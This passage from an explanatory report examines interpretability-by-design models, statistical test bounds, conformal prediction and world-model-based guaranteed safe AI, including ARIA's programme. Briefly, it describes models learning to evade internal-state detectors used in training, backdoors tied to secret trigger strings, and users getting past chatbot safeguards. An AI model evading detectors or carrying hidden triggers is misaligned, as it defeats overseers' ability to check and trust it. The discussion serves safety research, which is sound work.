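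Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 unnamed ones, and ε is whatever remains. The model scores each token y by the inner product of h with a vector W_y, so the score splits in the same way:

score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y.

This equation holds exactly for every text, with no condition on the world. But it would also hold for an ordinary language model and 33,000 random vectors, because the remainder ε makes up the difference whatever the vectors are. Madsen and colleagues warn that if the remainder accounts for most of the sum, the decomposition is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". The decomposition's usefulness depends on how small the remainder is and whether the names are accurate, and both have to be measured.

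Training sometimes leaves out the remainder at random to keep it small. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of the output scores on average after the main training. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people can read. It also adds up absolute values. If the named concepts contribute +5 to a score, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share comes out as 10/11, or 91%, even though they cancel out and the score equals the remainder.

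Madsen and colleagues decided to keep the remainder after they tried removing it altogether from a smaller model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Without it, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings, where guessing gives 25%.

Guide Labs got the names by having a language model tag 44 million passages and grouping the tags into concepts, then trained another model to label the whole training corpus. People saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted. The generated names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is good evidence that the names describe groups of passages, but the trained model may use a concept differently. A language model also rated how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.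 An average can hide many bad names, and even a well-named concept can carry extra information through leakage.

The concepts also explain only the last step. The module that handles them contains about 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary transformer determines which concepts are active. If an output depends on the concept "medical advice", the decomposition shows this exactly, but it doesn't show why the transformer activated that concept.

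Users can try to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal states. Because they add it in earlier layers too, the exact equation for the output doesn't predict the effect. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues steered towards them. They then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised its combined score for expressing the concept and writing well from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before this extra training.

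The masked tokens also help measure how much a word in the input matters, because we can replace the word with a blank and check what the model predicts. An ordinary language model is never trained on blanks, so its prediction may mean little, whereas Steerling is trained on them throughout. However, Steerling's attribution method follows the output's slope along a straight line from the blank's vector to the word's vector. Only the two ends of this line occur in training, because the points in between are mixtures of a blank and a word. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a path of states the model was trained on.

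### What the concepts cost

The table gives percentages from Madsen and colleagues' comparison with openly available models of similar size. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. The last column gives results on a different set of tests, after each model had been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests | Average of six tests, instruction-trained |
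|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is respectable, but after instruction training the gap grows to 26%. None of these models is close to the strongest ones of 2026. They also differ in training data and design, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

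A series of smaller models provides a better-controlled comparison. Madsen and colleagues trained the same designs with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation, and conclude that the module worsens performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. Their fitted curves don't establish this. For models that write from left to right, the curves imply that with unlimited scale, prediction error would fall to 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it. Taken literally, this means that models with the module would eventually perform far better than those without it.

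The explanation Madsen and colleagues give for the steeper curves is more likely. They say that the full list of concepts handicaps the smallest models, where it makes up as much as 89% of the parameters, and that this handicap shrinks as models grow, so the error falls faster than it otherwise would. The 90% confidence intervals for the two limits are also wide and overlap. The experiment is encouraging, but without an otherwise identical model that lacks the concepts, we don't know how much they worsen performance at eight billion parameters.

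### What is missing from a proof

The table lists what each structure implies separately from what researchers have measured. The last column gives a condition needed to turn the measurement into a guarantee.

| Imposed structure | True by construction | Only measured | Condition needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most weights are zero | Each matrix has few connections | Small circuits explain the model's behaviour on 20 tasks | The texts in use belong to a set that a proof about the circuit covers |
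| Scores split into concepts and a remainder | The parts add up to the score | The names fit and the remainder is small | The names match what users mean by them, on the texts they use |
| Training includes blanks | The model has seen blanks in place of words | Attributions identify the words that matter | Users' texts with words blanked out resemble the training texts |

The condition on users is easy to overlook. A nurse and an electrician understand "discharge" differently, so a label that is accurate for one can mislead the other.

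All the properties in the table concern explanations. Guaranteeing that the text is correct would first require a definition of "correct". Unlike a photograph with one correct class, a request to summarise a rental contract has many acceptable answers. The ground truth would have to specify which answers are acceptable for each request, and often for each user, since a tenant and a landlord may need to know about different clauses. It would also have to account for omissions, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

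It is also unclear whether to count correct claims or error-free answers. If an answer makes 20 claims, each independently right with probability 99%, the whole answer is free of errors with probability only 82%. Someone who needs one fact may care about the accuracy of each claim, while someone who signs the document may care whether all of it is correct.

Training teaches a language model to predict text that people wrote, so a perfect predictor would repeat a common misconception about as often as people do. Proving that a model predicts text well therefore wouldn't prove that its statements are true.

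Researchers avoid the problem of defining correctness by testing tasks with clear answers, such as the two-way choices in Gao and colleagues' experiments, exam questions and arithmetic. Guarantees are most realistic for similarly narrow properties, such as whether brackets match. Steerling's exact decomposition doesn't require a definition of correctness, because it applies equally to true and false sentences.

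### Whether to train for interpretability

Critics of imposed structure argue that designers rarely know how the world is organised. Imposing the wrong structure weakly leaves the model about as hard to understand as before, while imposing it strongly removes the flexibility that made the model capable. A structure that matched the world could make a model both more readable and more capable, but it would be hard to find. The relevant computation may also shift to parts of the model that people can't read.

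The measurements partly support the critics. Weight sparsity is a strong constraint and multiplies the computation by at least 100. Steerling's constraint is weak because any information can pass through the unnamed concepts or the remainder, and the smaller model got noticeably worse without the remainder. However, concepts accounted for a larger share of the output as Madsen and colleagues used more computation. This is evidence against the idea that larger models increasingly rely on the remainder, although they could be relying more on unnamed concepts.

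Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for shaping models during training. Goodfire develops interpretability techniques, so it has a commercial interest in this approach. The company proposes to analyse what a model would learn from each training example and then choose which of those things the model should learn. For example, a model trained on a mathematics solution written in pirate speech should learn the mathematics but not the pirate speech.

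The company concedes that the obvious method fails because models bypass it, as critics predict. If designers remove the "pirate" direction from each training update, the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Similarly, if they penalise a model whenever a detector finds unwanted activity in its internal states, the model can learn to evade the detector.

Goodfire reports that a modified method works better. To reduce made-up statements, Goodfire ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model and used the results as rewards in training. The model being trained can change the frozen copy's internal states only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own internal states. According to Goodfire, the method remained effective over billions of tokens, and the detector still worked on the trained model. The experiment is encouraging, but the model could still learn to write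 false statements that the detector misses.

Training a model with interpretability tools also makes those tools less trustworthy as an independent check on it. Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and different ones for testing. This helps only if a model that has learned to evade the training tools doesn't also evade the testing tools.

Supporters also argue that partial structure is useful because it leaves less to check. The circuit for closing strings supports this argument, since a person can inspect all 41 of its connections. The final version of Steerling uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, but anyone who wants to rule out a hidden influence also has to account for the remainder.

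The exact decomposition could be used to do this one token at a time. Suppose the chosen token scores 2 points more than the runner-up. If the named concepts contribute +3 to this lead and everything else contributes −1, the chosen token would still have outscored the runner-up on the named concepts alone. If the named concepts contribute −1 and everything else +3, the choice depended on the unreadable parts. A program could make this comparison against every other token and flag the choices that the named concepts don't support, much as the nearest-neighbour rule with rejection can return no answer. The flags would still depend on the names being accurate, and the reported average of 88% doesn't show how many choices would pass.

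## Checking the conditions against the world

People can check some of the conditions behind these guarantees completely, others only in part, and a few not at all.

### Five ways to check a condition

| How people check it | Example of a condition | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustively | No small set of attributes from these census records leads Arthur to a wrong class | Records nobody has seen yet |
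| By sampling | Merlin's features lead Arthur to the correct class for at least 95% of inputs | Rare inputs, and inputs from another source |
| From established science | A cart that brakes evenly needs four times the distance at twice the speed | How well this cart's brakes work today |
| By a complexity argument | Merlin and Arthur cannot find the most deceptive features in a realistic time | Whether this dataset is an easy case |
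| Not at all | The dataset has a small κ | Everything |

For the census records, a computer can try all 9,907 sets of one to seven attributes, so the precision bound no longer depends on the unknown α. The complexity argument is weaker because it leaves κ unchecked.

Measurements on photographs can refute class separation but never confirm it for all inputs. The same condition may be easier to check for the sensor that tells cracked parts from intact ones, because an engineer might be able to derive the gap between the readings from the sensor's physics.

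### What passing 3,000 tests establishes

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.1% and lower for any higher rate. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This means that the method gives too low a bound in at most 5% of cases.

In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

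*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI safety, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. However, a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million miles, the car would have to cover about three million miles without a failure.

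The tests must also be independent. If 3,000 images come from 30 drives, and the images from each drive all succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent tests. The bound is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

When a system passes every test, this calculation gives a much tighter bound than the general formula that Wäldchen and colleagues use for completeness and soundness. With 3,000 test inputs in each class, their formula adds 2.7 percentage points to each measured error. If Arthur made no errors, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 0.15%, even after allowing for four error rates (two in each class). With κ/α = 2, this raises the guaranteed precision from 0.92 to more than 0.99.

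No number of sampled tests can establish that a system never fails. If it fails on one input in a million, 3,000 random tests have a 0.3% chance of finding a failure. This matters most when somebody is deliberately looking for failures. A developer could train a model to misbehave whenever a text contains a secret string of 20 letters. There are more than 10²⁸ such strings, so random testing would almost never find the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on hidden triggers that are hard to detect for cryptographic reasons.

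A low failure rate may not be low enough either. At 0.1%, a system that answers a million requests a day could fail on 1,000 of them. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses proposed training methods that would keep a model honest in all but a small share of cases, and argues that this isn't enough where one error could cause large-scale harm. It therefore discusses whether developers could limit what a system can do in the remaining cases, or let it decline to answer.

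We can extend test results to untested inputs only if some structure connects the two. Suppose a network's score never falls as a sensor reading rises. If a test shows that the score is above the threshold for "cracked" at a reading of 0.6, then it is also above the threshold at every higher reading. We would still have to check whether parts with those readings are actually cracked.

### Features that the test data misrepresent

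Sampling bounds apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test data. The Merlin-Arthur bound can help expose a difference between the test data and the world, as the example of water and boats showed. Wäldchen and colleagues also work out how many inputs this covers. Let d(z) be the difference between the precision of a feature z in the test data and its precision in the world.

Let s be the shortfall of Merlin's guaranteed average precision from 1. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − s/δ of the test inputs have a feature z for which

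precision of z in the world ≥ 1 − δ − d(z).

In the earlier example, the guaranteed average precision was 0.91, so s is 0.09. With δ = 0.3, the inequality holds for at least 70% of the test inputs. Suppose Merlin sends the feature "water" for 40% of the test inputs, but its precision in the world is only 0.5. At most 30% of the inputs can be exceptions, so the inequality must hold for water, and d(z) must be at least 0.2. The test data therefore give an inaccurate measure of how strongly water indicates the class.

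Wäldchen and colleagues summarise this by saying that any feature Merlin sends is either informative or misrepresented in the dataset. That is more than they prove, because in this example the features for up to 30% of the test inputs could be neither. The 70% is also a share of test inputs, and Merlin may send the bad features more often in use. (Their printed formula multiplies by α where the main theorem divides by it, so that a weaker Morgana would give a stronger guarantee. The figures here follow the main theorem.)

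### When the inputs change

Dalrymple and colleagues report that testers evaluated ChatGPT in great detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. The public included many people who were trying to break the system, and they could copy whatever worked. OpenAI had not proved any guarantee that relied on these tests, but a sampling bound would have failed for the same reason.

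Suppose a prompt that defeats the precautions makes up one in a million of the testers' requests. The testers will probably see no failures in 3,000 random requests, and their 0.1% bound on the failure rate is correct for requests like theirs. If users then share the prompt until it makes up 1% of all requests, the failure rate is ten times the bound, although nobody has changed the model.

A shift detector is a program that compares incoming inputs with the test inputs and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. It can catch large changes in how often each kind of input occurs, but detecting small changes takes a lot of data. If the share of some rare input doubles from 1% to 2%, we expect two examples instead of one among the next 100 inputs, a difference that chance could easily explain. A detector that runs once a day with a 5% false alarm rate will also raise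 about 18 false alarms a year.

Some changes can't be detected from the inputs alone. Suppose a factory switches to a new alloy, and cracked parts now give the readings that intact parts used to give, and vice versa. If half of the parts were cracked before and half are cracked now, the readings as a whole can look exactly the same even though every answer is wrong. As Gokavarapu and colleagues note, unlabelled data cannot determine how much the relation between inputs and labels has changed. To find out, somebody has to cut open some of the new parts. Checking a fresh random sample each month gives a new bound, which covers only that month.

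*Conformal prediction* is a way to attach a guarantee to any classifier, whatever its structure. Instead of one class, it returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works like this:

1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate a score for how badly the correct class fits according to the network, such as 1 minus the probability the network gives it.
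3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

This works because the new input's score for its correct class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the other 99, provided all 100 examples come from the same source in random order. The new score is at or below the threshold if its rank is at most 90, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

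The guarantee holds even for a useless network, but its sets will contain nearly all the classes. The proof does require *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. Distribution shift usually breaks this condition. Weighting the examples can restore the guarantee under two further conditions on the world: we know exactly how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and the labels still relate to the inputs as before.

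Even without a shift, the 90% is only an average. If a rare disease accounts for 5% of patients, the sets could omit it for every patient who has it and still meet the target. Small sets can also be less reliable than large ones. Suppose a two-class classifier returns both classes for 50 out of 100 inputs and a single class for the other 50. If ten of the single answers are wrong, the sets contain the correct class 90% of the time, but the single answers are right only 80% of the time.

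### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to write down their assumptions about the world in a form that a proof can use. Their design, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

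The neural network verifiers described earlier prove statements about a network's outputs, and a world model makes it possible to prove statements about the effects of those outputs too.

A warehouse cart that carries parcels is a small example. In the world model, the cart travels at up to 2 metres per second, starts braking within 0.1 seconds of a signal and then slows by at least 5 metres per second every second. Anything else on the floor may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The specification is that the cart never touches anything while moving. A simple controller triggers the brakes whenever a sensor detects an object within 2.2 metres, and the cart stays still until the area is clear.

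The cart stops within 0.5 seconds of the signal and covers at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 metres. In that time, another object can cover at most 1.5 metres. Together they close a gap of at most 2.1 metres, so the cart always stops before they touch, provided the sensor detects every object before it comes within 2.2 metres. This condition fails if somebody steps out from behind a shelf closer than that. The proof holds whichever neural network chooses the cart's route, because the controller can override the network.

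Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low, a causal model that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws ranks higher still. They accept that different parts of one system may need different grades, since we understand sensors better than societies.

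One way to handle doubts about the world model is to include them in the calculation. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan of 1,000 steps is safe in the model, and the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance of error is at most one in a million per step, the figure is 99.9%. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on the model's error rate, which the proof does not establish and people have to estimate from samples or scientific knowledge.

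### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt in this report to build such a system is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

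The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a planned project to train specialised AI systems for this work because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems, but let existing projects of that kind finish.

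Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she moves £18 million from training AI systems to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It is due to end in late 2027.

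Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a programming language has exact rules and a program's behaviour follows from them. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. But a proof about software holds only if the hardware works as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Because the programme now focuses on cybersecurity, it has not yet shown whether its original idea works where world models are hardest to write.

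### Objections to world models

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that we can formalise the safety of a car as a whole, even though it may be impossible to formalise what counts as correct object detection. Nobody can write a formal definition of a pedestrian that includes a child in a dinosaur costume and excludes a life-size photograph on a bus. The cart's specification formalises safety without such a definition by covering every object, human or not.

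However, such caution quickly becomes impractical outside a warehouse. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 2.5 seconds to stop, including half a second to react. In that time, somebody jogging at 3 metres per second covers more than 7 metres. A car that had to rule out every possible collision would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. To drive at a normal speed, it must predict who will step into the road, which brings back the problem of recognising people and their intentions.

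*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects more broadly that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of formal rules, and that even if they did, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that our best physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside those domains. But they concede that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

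In some cases a designer can do without the missing science. A DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens needs no model of biology, and Dalrymple and colleagues include a machine like this among their near-term goals. The proof would cover only the sequences on the list, so the machine might still produce an unlisted dangerous one.

Social detail is harder to avoid, because whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on who receives it and what they do with it. For complicated human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should allow a set of possible reactions and that the verifier should check every one. This works for the cart because a person's speed has a limit. For advice, a set that includes every possible reaction will usually include a harmful one, so the verifier would reject almost everything. A narrower set would let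 more advice through, but somebody would have to justify leaving out the other reactions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI system could do great damage with a model that is accurate in only a few respects, whereas a safety guarantee needs a model that covers every way the damage could be done. Humans might also be unable to read or check the system's model.

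*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that the design only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on whether the world model is easier to check than the network. For the cart it clearly is, because measuring brakes is easier than predicting everything a neural network might do. For the chatbot, a model of how people respond to advice may be harder to check than the chatbot itself.

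Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has limits in principle. One of his reasons is that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. This result, like the hardness results for sufficient reasons, concerns the worst case. Designers only need to verify the system they build, and they can choose one that is easy to verify.

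A complete world model might also seem to make the network unnecessary. A formal model that determined which photographs show a cat could classify them itself. This objection is strong for recognition tasks, where specifying the correct answer is most of the work. Even there, a network could be useful for finding answers quickly if the model were only fast enough to check them.

The objection is much weaker when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays well. The rules are a complete world model for the game, but they don't specify which move is best. Likewise, the cart's world model doesn't specify the best route to a parcel.

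### Measuring a few quantities instead

Some guarantees need only a few facts about the world. The cart's proof uses four numbers and an assumption about the sensor, conformal prediction needs only exchangeable examples, and the Merlin-Arthur bound needs five numbers instead of a model of all possible images. How useful this is depends on whether people can check those facts. For example, a mechanic can test the cart's brakes every morning, but nobody can test κ in the Merlin-Arthur bound.

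People can also keep checking the conditions while the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that compare what happens with what the world model allows, and a simple, trustworthy backup system that takes over when the two disagree. The backup is necessary because switching a system off can be dangerous, for example when it is controlling a moving car. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. This shortens the period each proof has to cover.

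A monitor can still detect a broken condition too late to preserve the guarantee. Suppose somebody spills water in the warehouse, and on the wet floor the cart slows by only 2 metres per second every second. It now needs 1.1 seconds and 1.2 metres to stop, and a person can approach by 3.3 metres in that time, so it would have to start braking when the person is 4.5 metres away instead of 2.2. The cart can measure how quickly it slows down and reduce its top speed after one slow stop, but the guarantee doesn't hold during that first stop.
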